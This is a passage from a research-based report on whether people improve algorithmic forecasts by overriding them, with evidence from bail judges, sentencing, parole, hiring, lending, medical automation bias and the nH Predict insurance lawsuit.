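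A more sophisticated model might use the pattern of entries, since Berg and colleagues found that quick re-entries and falling debt figures predicted default. But officers who discovered this could enter the false figure the first time, and some may already have been doing so. Loans from officers with more experience of the rating system tended to default more often, and Berg and colleagues suggest that experience helped officers reach the rating they wanted in fewer attempts.

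It may be cheaper to change what staff gain from reporting a false number. Hertzberg and colleagues found that loan officers reported more accurately, and included more bad news, when they expected a colleague to take over their borrowers soon. A successor would expose any problems they had hidden, which would hurt their careers more than reporting the problems themselves. However, a bank that rotates officers regularly loses some of the knowledge they build up about their borrowers. A bank could also tie bonuses to repayment, but it would have to wait to see which loans defaulted, and its officers might turn away risky applicants who were still worth lending to.

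## Whether overrides make decisions better: evidence from courts, lending and hiring

Overrides by bail judges on fixed salaries are a better test of what people can add to a forecast than overrides by loan officers who earn a bonus for every loan. The bonus gives loan officers a reason to approve some bad loans, while the judges have much less reason to make wrong decisions. But researchers can't just compare the results of a judge's decisions with the results of following the recommendations, because the judge may be stricter or more lenient than whoever set the cutoff for the recommendations.

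### Comparing at the same release rate

Suppose a score recommends releasing 90 of 100 defendants before trial, and 13 of those 90 would fail to appear in court. A judge who sees the score releases only 80 of those 90, and 12 of them fail to appear. She has prevented one failure by jailing ten more people. Jailing ten of the 90 at random would have prevented about 1.4 failures on average, so her result is no evidence that she can judge risk.

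A fair test compares the judge with the score at her own release rate. She released 80 people, and 12 failed to appear. If she had released the 80 people with the lowest scores, ten would have failed to appear. Her overrides therefore made her decisions less accurate, regardless of how many people the court ought to jail. Wanting to be stricter would not explain the difference, because she could have jailed just as many people by choosing the 20 with the highest scores.

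The two extra failures come from a small number of swaps. Suppose 72 of the people she released were also among the 80 with the lowest scores. That means she released eight people with higher scores, four of whom failed to appear, and jailed eight people with lower scores, two of whom would have failed to appear. Because of selective labels, the court can count the four failures among the people she released but not the two that jail prevented, so anyone running this test has to estimate the second number.

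### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the US, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The law let judges consider only these two kinds of misconduct, which makes mistakes easier to define.

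The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. They did pay attention to the advice, since the share of defendants they released fell by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

As in the New York bail study, the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below a given score had been released. For that group of defendants, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people the judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Many judges already released most people with low scores, so the line didn't have to go far beyond the data. The researchers repeated this for a range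 of cutoffs to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if each judge had released the same share of defendants but chosen them by score.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the score. Across all judges, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the score. Following the score without changing how many people each judge released would have prevented about 300 offences a year. These numbers come from the 2023 version of the study, and the 90% figure also appears in the later journal version.

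The researchers estimate that 69% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random, though the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to well over 90%. The overall figures also suggest that the judges jailed people who were less risky than those they released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. Out of every 100 defendants, releasing the 17 who were jailed would have added only one or two people to the roughly 13 who committed misconduct, a rate of about 9% among those 17. Given the margin of error, the two groups might have been equally risky, but that would still be a poor result for a system that jails people because of their risk.

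As in New York, a judge might do badly only because she cares more about preventing violence than about preventing missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each offence weighted by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the score. When they split defendants by race, age, education or severity of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the score in every group. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities in release than the score would have, but more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so weaker judges weren't giving up accuracy for fairness.

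When the researchers replaced the score, a simple points system, with a machine-learning model like the one in the New York bail study, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%. A court with a better model would have fewer judges whose overrides were worth keeping.

### What the better judges did

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to be worse than the score from the rest. Misconduct was 3.5 percentage points higher among the first group than if they had followed the score, and 1.5 points lower among the others.

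Both groups of judges overrode the score about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for people with similar records, so a court could not have identified its weaker judges by counting overrides. Years of experience, gender, political affiliation and having a law degree didn't predict a judge's performance either. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

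To find out where the difference came from, the researchers built a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts that went into the score, such as prior arrests. The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the score. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. So the groups seem to have used the recorded facts in much the same way and differed in how they used everything else. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar result from New York, where a model trained to copy judges' bail decisions did better than the judges.

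Some of the other information was in the same report. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged by court staff as a danger to others, although these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

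The weaker judges also reacted to other people's crimes. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, even though the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. The better judges' release rate didn't detectably change after such cases.

The better judges' results may also be partly due to the conditions they set for release. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision and 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage came from changing what defendants did. They may have been no better at predicting what those defendants would do if released without help. A court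 could still benefit from a judge's skill at choosing conditions by letting her set them and using the score to decide whom to release.

Judges' performance was fairly stable over time. Judges whose misconduct rates exceeded the score's by one percentage point more than other judges' in the first half of their cases exceeded it by about 0.7 points more, on average, in the second half. That supports giving more freedom to people with good records. However, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to rank individual judges reliably.

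It's also unclear whether ranking the judges would be worth the effort in this city. The two groups' averages imply that the better judges heard about a fifth of the cases. Taking overrides away from every judge would have cut misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, and taking them away from only the weaker judges would have cut it by about 2.7. Telling the judges apart would therefore gain the court only about a third of a point, and it would lose some of that whenever it put a judge in the wrong group. Discretion might be worth more in New York. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan found that replacing the judges who make systematic mistakes with a model would improve decisions there, but that replacing every judge would do so only under some views about what bail policy should achieve.

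### Sentencing and young offenders in Virginia

Comparing release rates works when officials have a single aim that researchers can measure. But a sentencing judge may lawfully consider what a crime deserves as well as the risk of reoffending, so when her decision looks like a bad prediction, she may have predicted the risk accurately and chosen not to act on it.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a risk score that Virginia's courts began using in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation to keep them out of jail or prison. The score changed judges' decisions, but there was no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

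The figures here come from Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft, and some may have changed before publication. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all those recommended for an alternative received one. Sentences got shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, so the total hardly changed. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had been helping judges put the right people in prison.

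One reason is that judges were reluctant to jail the young. Age is among the best predictors of crime, so defendants under 23 tended to get high risk scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same theft, and their chances of reoffending are 50% and 20%. A judge who cares only about preventing crime will jail the younger one, but a judge who thinks the younger one deserves a second chance may jail neither, or only the older one, without having misjudged either defendant's risk.

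The score still made sentencing somewhat harsher for young defendants. Relative to older defendants, their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences became 12% longer. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. The judges' overrides prevented most of the potential increase, but whether that made the decisions better depends on the purpose of sentencing.

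In the published simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that reoffending would have been slightly higher, which the legislature might have accepted, since it introduced the score mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Like the New York simulation, this one assumes that the people judges locked up would have behaved like released people with the same score, so it may understate the crime a binding rule would have led to.

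Other overrides are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high risk scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Statewide, they found no evidence that the score affected racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most.

Strict adherence to the score also couldn't have prevented much crime, because the score predicted reoffending only weakly. Even under ideal conditions, predictions from the available data explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The score could still sort people into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, but judges may already have known much of the information it reflected. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

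### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Both studies had to reconstruct what would have happened without overrides or without a score. A randomised trial can avoid some of this guesswork. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Wisconsin to test whether recommendations help people make better decisions. Later papers from the same project appeared in 2023 and 2025.

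In the trial described earlier, judges followed about 70% of the recommendations they saw, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those in cases without recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and the result was the same for men and women and for defendants of different races.

The trial is good evidence against a large benefit from showing judges this score, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. The main outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases. If half the cases were in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 4 percentage points between the groups. The trial would probably not have detected an effect of 2.4 points, the average harm from overrides in the mid-Atlantic city.

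The trial also had no group of cases in which judges had to follow the recommendation, so it couldn't directly test whether they should be free to override it. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated in 2025 that making the PSA's recommendations binding in that court would have led to more mistakes than leaving decisions to the judges alone, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

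*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the same score, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Here the judges were much harsher than the recommendations. In 53% of the cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, the judge imposed cash bail even though the PSA would have recommended release without bail. When judges saw the PSA, this fell to 46%, and the share of all defendants released without cash bail rose from about 18% to about 24%.

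So the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient in Utah. This may be partly because each place uses its own rules to turn PSA scores into recommendations. A court could make its judges' overrides look harsh or lenient by moving its cutoffs, without changing anyone's forecast, so it matters to compare judges and scores at the same release rate.

Whether the score improved decisions in Utah depends on how bad cash bail is compared with a new crime. Imai and colleagues tried a range of values for each. They also tried adding a further harm when a judge imposes cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime even without it. The more harm is assigned to cash bail, the better decisions made with the score look, because they imposed it less often. County officials who think cash bail does little harm could reach a different conclusion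 from the same trial.

Imai and colleagues also object, as Liu and colleagues do, that a risk score doesn't show whom an intervention would help. A judge's overrides can therefore seem inconsistent to an analyst who looks only at the scores. For example, she may impose bail on only one of two defendants with the same score because she can tell that bail would change only his behaviour.

### When a mandatory rule became advice

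The Wisconsin and Utah trials changed what judges saw, while a 2005 US Supreme Court ruling changed only the authority of the recommendation. Federal sentencing guidelines use a table to convert the seriousness of an offence and the offender's criminal record into a range of months in prison. Judges had to sentence within that range in most cases until the ruling, *United States v. Booker*. The court held that the mandatory system violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were establishing facts that increased sentences. It therefore made the guidelines advisory, though judges still had to calculate the range and take it into account.

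In 2014 Crystal Yang published an analysis of almost 400,000 federal defendants. She found that differences in sentencing between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory, so an offender's sentence depended more on which judge he got. The guidelines' ranges still influenced judges, even though they were no longer binding.

It's hard to tell whether sentences became better or worse, because the guidelines are only partly a forecast. A long criminal record predicts further crime, which is one reason it raises the recommended sentence. But the punishment an offender deserves depends mostly on the seriousness of the offence, and no later event can show that he deserved 48 months instead of 60. *Booker* made sentencing worse if the differences between judges came from moods and prejudices, but it may have made sentencing better if they came from judges noticing things that weren't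 in the table. Even then, two judges who noticed the same things should have given similar sentences.

### Hiring, lending and parole

The comparison is simpler in one respect for hiring, because a manager with five vacancies hires five people whether or not she follows a test, so she can't look better just by being stricter. In 2018 Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of job tests at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service work. Managers saw each applicant's test rating but could hire someone with a worse rating. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who more often overrode the test made worse hires.

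In the bail study, by contrast, judges' override rates were unrelated to their skill. One possible explanation for the hiring result is that most managers had little useful information to add, so each additional override did more harm. But a manager whose best applicants keep turning down the job may also have to override the test more often and end up with worse staff, for reasons unrelated to her judgment. Employers also have a selective labels problem, because they never see rejected applicants at work.

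Overrides have done better in lending. A field experiment published in 2020 by Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta found that letting some lenders adjust the credit limits a model suggested improved lending results. A lender may know, for example, that a customer has just lost a big contract before this shows up in the model's data. A lender who bears the loss when a customer doesn't pay also has a clear reason to use such information well. But Agarwal and Ben-David found that discretion led to much worse results when a lender paid its officers for the volume of loans they made.

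Parole officers in Georgia also seem to have made better decisions by overriding a score, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The score, from 1 to 10, recommends standard, high or specialised supervision for people leaving prison. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 cases with scores near the cutoffs between these levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the score recommended, 55% of the parolees were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% when officers followed the score and 63% when they chose lighter supervision. Using the random assignment of officers to parolees, they conclude that the stricter overrides reduced reoffending and the more lenient ones had no significant effect.

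But stricter supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone. If it lowered every parolee's risk by seven percentage points, an officer who picked people at random for extra supervision would get the same improvement as one who picked those who needed it most. To show that officers chose well, the researchers would have to compare them with a rule that gave the same amount of extra supervision to the people with the next-highest scores. The bail study used the same test for decisions about jail. The more lenient overrides are more promising because they saved officers' time, but the researchers could have missed a small increase in reoffending.

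### Why the results differ

Some of these decision-makers had much more information than others. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from the report before the hearing, a video call that typically lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to notice anything the report left out. The child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County heard the caller and could look up the family's records, and they caught many of the score's errors. But access to information can't explain why some bail judges did better than others, since they all received the same kind of report.

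Feedback may matter more. When a defendant commits a crime on pretrial release in that city, the new case generally goes to a different judge. The judge who released him may never find out, while the judge who gets the new case may become harsher because of someone else's mistake. The opposite mistake, jailing someone who would have been safe to release, stays hidden, as McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*, so a judge could keep making it for 20 years without seeing any evidence that she was wrong. This lack of feedback would help explain why experienced judges were no better than new ones. A lender also doesn't learn whether the applicants she rejected would have repaid, but she does find out which of her customers fail to pay.

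Courts could give judges some of this feedback. A judge could receive a yearly list of the people she released against the score's advice, with what happened to them and how often people with similar scores committed misconduct. She would still not know how the people she jailed would have behaved, but the court could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released. The list might make judges more cautious, because it would show only the releases they could be blamed for. A court could reduce this risk by including the estimates for the people they jailed.

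Differences in aims are easier to deal with if the institution settles them before it counts overrides. Virginia could have set a more lenient cutoff for defendants under 23, so that judges could follow the recommendation without abandoning the tradition of leniency to the young. The state could then have learned more from the remaining overrides about how well its judges assess risk. Leaving age out of the score would be worse, because a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same record would get the same forecast even though their risks differ.

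How to improve judges' skill is less clear. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the most relevant facts that the score omits, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. The better judges did pay more attention to these facts, but that doesn't show that other judges would improve by copying them. For example, the better judges may have been good at recognising which defendants with a mental illness needed treatment, while a judge who is taught that mental illness matters might start jailing everyone with a diagnosis. A court could test the training by giving it to a random half of its judges and comparing both halves' decisions with the score a year later.

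## Whether people given an override really use it: evidence from medicine and automation bias

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode their score often, and mostly for the worse. Other people with the same freedom rarely override. Some trust the machine too much to check it, and some follow it even when they can see it is wrong, because disagreeing could get them into trouble.

This excessive trust, or automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they act on wrong output, and omission errors when they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose seven in every 100 hospital patients have sepsis. At the rates reported earlier, the Epic Sepsis Model would give about two correct alerts and 16 false alarms, and miss five patients with sepsis. A doctor who always followed the model would make 16 commission errors by treating the false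 alarms, and five omission errors by assuming that patients without an alert were safe.

Research on these errors began in aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers who had it did worse at monitoring than those who didn't, because they missed events it failed to point out. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it.

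A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. In medicine, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found clinicians gave up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice at rates of 6% to 11%. It also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. If doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would add about five more errors.

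### Experts who gave way to wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested doctors' reliance on a chatbot in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. They gave 44 doctors six written cases, along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on their diagnoses, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, they scored about 24 points lower than the others on those cases. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

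Rosbach and colleagues used a real model's mistakes instead of planted ones. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. One common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that threshold, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

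The experts first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images again, now with the model's estimates, which were very accurate for about half of the images and often badly wrong for the rest. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

The model made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of their 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the model's side of the 25% line, and more of these switches were wrong than right. In 29 of them, the model was right and the expert's first answer had been wrong. In the other 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates, the expert had been right and the model was wrong.

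The 7% may make the experts look more resistant than they were, because it counts every estimate, including those where the model was right. If the expert had been right and the model wrong in 150 of the 560 cases, the experts would have followed the model in a quarter of the cases where it could have misled them. But some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the model. An expert who estimates 23% one day might easily say 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the model's help.

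In their final estimates, the experts gave the model almost as much weight as their own first answers. An expert who had correctly said 20%, and then saw the model say 40%, would typically end up at about 29%, on the wrong side of the threshold. Averaging the two estimates is sensible when the model is as accurate as the expert, but the experts also moved towards the model's estimates when those were poor, though by less. They gave the model more weight when they had only ten seconds. The time limit didn't make wrong switches more common, but when experts did switch wrongly, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. More experienced experts relied on the model less.

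### Warnings that doctors dismiss

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Researchers call it alert fatigue when clinicians override alerts because they see too many of them, but a high override rate doesn't prove that this has happened. A warning about a mild interaction between two drugs may be correct and still give the doctor no good reason to change the prescription.

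Whether people check a machine's output depends partly on how often checking finds something useful. Suppose a model is wrong about one patient in 100, and a doctor needs five minutes to check each forecast. She would spend more than eight hours finding one mistake, so she might understandably stop checking. With the sepsis alerts, she would spend 90 minutes checking 18 patients and find two with sepsis, which is a much better use of her time. But 16 of those alerts would be false alarms that interrupt her work, while she would almost never see the more reliable model fail. She may therefore come to ignore alerts she should check, and to wrongly trust the lack of an alert when a patient looks ill.

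Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnoses when a system disagreed with them. People also rely on machines more when the output is hard to verify. Some experiments found that time pressure made people rely on automation more, while others found that it made them rely on it less.

### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

An official may also follow a recommendation that hasn't changed her mind. Albright's explanation for the change in Kentucky was that an official recommendation shields judges from some of the blame.

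Suppose a judge thinks a bad release would harm her ten times as much as jailing someone unnecessarily. She will release only defendants whose risk is below about 9%. If an official recommendation to release halves the blame she would face, a bad release would harm her only five times as much as an unnecessary jailing, and she will release anyone below about 17%. A defendant with a 12% risk now goes free, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

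To test whether judges were simply responding to better information, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no recorded risk factors, meaning no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions. Judges could see that these people were low-risk without a score. Yet after the law introduced the recommendation, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group. Better information about risk can hardly explain that increase. Judges may have expected less blame if they followed the recommendation, but they may also have wanted to respect the legislature's policy or, when busy, preferred whatever the form suggested. Albright describes her results as consistent with reduced blame, but she didn't measure blame directly.

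Automation bias and self-protection should leave different patterns in the records. People who simply trust a machine will tend to follow it whatever it recommends, while people protecting themselves will follow it when that is safer for them and override it when it isn't. Immigration officers at ICE often overrode recommendations to release but hardly ever those to detain, which looks more like self-protection. But they may also just have believed in detention, so the pattern alone can't establish their motive.

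The effect also occurs without a computer. Albright cites a study of cases in which people had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Judges gave longer sentences when the recommendation was too high and shorter ones when it was too low.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The alleged pressure on staff is much more direct in the dispute over UnitedHealth's forecasts of nursing-home stays. According to the families' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients. It then estimates what care the patient will need, how long she will stay and when she should leave.

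Ross and Herman traced one such forecast through the records of Frances Walter, a patient whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care. The algorithm predicted she would need 16.6 days. Two days before the insurer denied further coverage, a NaviHealth medical director cited that figure in arguing that she had recovered enough to lose it. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

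In their complaint, the families suing UnitedHealth allege that it used the forecasts in place of doctors' judgment, and they repeat STAT's reports of the 1% target and of discipline for staff. According to AHCJ, an association of health journalists, STAT also reported that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm when case managers argued for more time. If that is true, neither the case manager nor the physician reviewer was an independent check on the forecast, though both could have departed from it.

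A 1% target would restrict staff severely even if the forecasts were right on average. Suppose a case manager has ten patients, each forecast to need ten days and equally likely to need six or 14. If she gives each patient exactly the days they need, the total will exceed 101 days about 38% of the time. In those cases, she can meet the target only by sending someone home too early.

UnitedHealth still maintains that doctors make the coverage decisions. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's, reports its subsidiary Optum's statement that nH Predict helps carers plan patients' recovery. *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, published by KFF Health News in 2023, quotes a naviHealth spokesman saying that the predictions were "estimates only", and notes that the company's website advertised savings for insurers. A forecast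 can both help with planning and save money, so these statements are compatible. But Optum also says that it shares the forecasts with providers and caregivers, while the families allege that patients and doctors who asked for them were told they were proprietary.

The complaint alleges that the model has a 90% error rate, because over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. But the reversal rate isn't the model's error rate, since people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The complaint also says that roughly 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials would never be reviewed. The 0.2% figure may not apply to these patients, because it comes from research on insurance sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, and they had Medicare Advantage, the private alternative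 to traditional Medicare.

There is also evidence that the tool cut care of little value. Dinerstein (2026), in *The AIgorithm That Said No*, describes the one peer-reviewed study of the tool's effect, which found that the tool reduced care after hospital stays by 13%. Patients were about as likely to enter a nursing home as before, but the share who stayed more than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%. The reductions were larger in for-profit nursing homes, which have more to gain from keeping patients longer. Deaths and hospital readmissions did not rise.

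Those results count against the idea that the denials were mostly dangerous, but patients may still have been worse off. A woman who can't dress herself may struggle at home for weeks without dying or returning to hospital. Some families may also have paid for further care themselves, as the complaint alleges, and good outcomes would then be partly due to care the insurer had refused to cover.

Nursing-home stays also shortened across Medicare Advantage, so simply comparing the years before and after the tool was introduced would overstate its effect. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* analysed 3.5 million hospitalisations and found that nursing-home stays fell by 6.3 days more under Medicare Advantage than under traditional Medicare between 2015 and 2021. Tachibana (2025), in *Less Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries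 Does Not Mean Worse Health*, reports that Medicare Advantage patients received less care but did not die or return to hospital more often, and suggests that traditional Medicare may be paying for unnecessary care.

None of this research can establish whether staff were free to disagree with the forecast, but the lawsuit might. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017, including everything that analyses or discusses nH Predict. According to Becker's, the company must also produce performance reviews and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors, and name those involved in denying care to 300 patients. The judge noted a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. The judge refused the families' requests for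 the model's source code and for all employee disciplinary records. The order doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

### Admissions officers who were hard to sway

Admissions officers at a selective US university seem to have had much more freedom. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment there with 19,545 applications in 2022. Showing officers a deliberately low score would have been unfair, so the researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but had learned from slightly different sets of past applications. For each applicant, they chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The models' scores, which ran from 1 to 10, differed for 73% of applicants, by two points on average.

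When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so an effect of one point would mean a quarter more admissions. That isn't far below the 30–40% increase that Albright found for borderline cases in Kentucky.

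The officers had good reasons not to rely on the score. They could read letters of recommendation, which the models never used. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, with no cutoff and no recommendation to admit or reject, so an officer could turn down a high scorer without contradicting official advice. Lee and colleagues point out that their result is consistent with officers ignoring the score, but also with officers using it and disregarding small differences. Every application came with a score, so the experiment can't show how the officers would have decided without one.

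### What happens after a year of advice

Most experiments on advice also provide little evidence about what happens once people get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. The paper separates several effects that most trials combine.

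Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 20 patients in 100 before she starts using a model. On her first day with it, she misdiagnoses 12 in 100. After a year she checks its answers less carefully and misdiagnoses 18. If the model then breaks down for a day, she misdiagnoses 26, because she is out of practice.

| Effect | Comparison | Change in errors per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | First day with the model, against never having it | 8 fewer |
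| Habituation effect | After a year with the model, against the first day with it | 6 more |
| Overall effect | After a year with the model, against never having it | 2 fewer |
| Skilling effect | A day without the model after a year with it, against never having it | 6 more |

A one-day trial would show the model preventing eight errors, though its lasting benefit is two. A longer trial can overstate the benefit too. If researchers hide the model's advice for a random half of the doctor's patients, and using it for the other half changes her habits just as much, they will compare 18 errors with advice to 26 without it and again report a benefit of eight. The comparison is misleading because she now makes more errors without advice than she would if she had never had the model.

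Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some doctors always have the model, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. This design separates the effects but gives less precise results, so a hospital may need to enrol more doctors. The Wisconsin trial of a pretrial score randomised individual cases. Its researchers found no sign that seeing the score in one case affected later decisions, but they acknowledged that their test might have missed an effect.

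Experience can make people rely on a machine less as well as more. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which a model's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice, and Virginia's judges used their risk score less over the years. A hospital that measures reliance only once, just after introducing a model, may therefore miss staff later relying on it too much or too little.

### What might help people disagree when they should

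Making doctors record their own judgment before they see the forecast should reduce omission errors, because they have to examine patients whom the model doesn't flag. It also lets a hospital see how the advice changes doctors' judgments. Rosbach and colleagues could count the 38 times experts switched to a wrong answer only because they had the experts' first answers.

The same experiment shows the limits of this remedy, since the experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and still moved nearly halfway towards the model's. A judgment made a minute ago might be easier to hold on to. But deciding first may make people resist good advice as well as bad. With many drug alerts, the doctor has already chosen the drug when the warning appears, and she usually keeps her choice. Deciding first suits tasks in which doctors are nearly as good as the model and have information it lacks.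 If the model is far better, deciding first could reduce the number of correct diagnoses overall.

Explanations seem a weak safeguard on their own. The pathology experts saw which cells the model had detected and examples meant to explain its reasoning, but some still abandoned correct answers. The planted errors also misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

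A hospital may do better to show staff fewer alerts. Suppose a sepsis model gives 20 correct alerts and 160 false ones per 1,000 patients, and tired staff act on 30% of each. They treat six patients who have sepsis and 48 who don't. If the hospital raises the cutoff for an alert, the model might give ten correct alerts and 60 false ones. If staff then act on 80% of each, they will treat eight patients with sepsis and still 48 without it, even though the model detects half as many cases. The hospital would need to measure how staff respond to the new cutoff, because if they still ignored 70% of the alerts, they would treat only three patients with sepsis.

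People who are told to watch for mistakes still have to work out where to look. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. An institution with two good models could show staff both forecasts and ask them to look hardest at the cases where the forecasts differ most. In the admissions experiment, the scores were at least three points apart for about a fifth of applicants. But models trained on the same records can make the same mistakes, and staff might come to treat agreement between them as proof that the forecasts are right.

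These measures do little for a case manager who already knows that a forecast is wrong but fears for her job. To help her, her employer would have to drop any target for agreeing with forecasts and judge her on whether the facts she recorded justified a longer stay. Similarly, a hospital could promise doctors the same protection for a well-documented override as for following the protocol. But a doctor still has a reason to follow a forecast she doesn't believe if she is more likely to face an inquiry when an override goes wrong than when the protocol does.

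## How the law tells the two apart and who answers for the decision

The law usually treats a doctor who follows a forecast she doesn't believe as having made the decision herself. Some laws give people special rights against decisions made by a machine alone, but most of those rights don't apply if a person had the final say. An institution can therefore avoid legal duties by keeping a person in the process and calling the forecast advisory, no matter how rarely that person disagrees with it.

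### The credit score that counted as a decision

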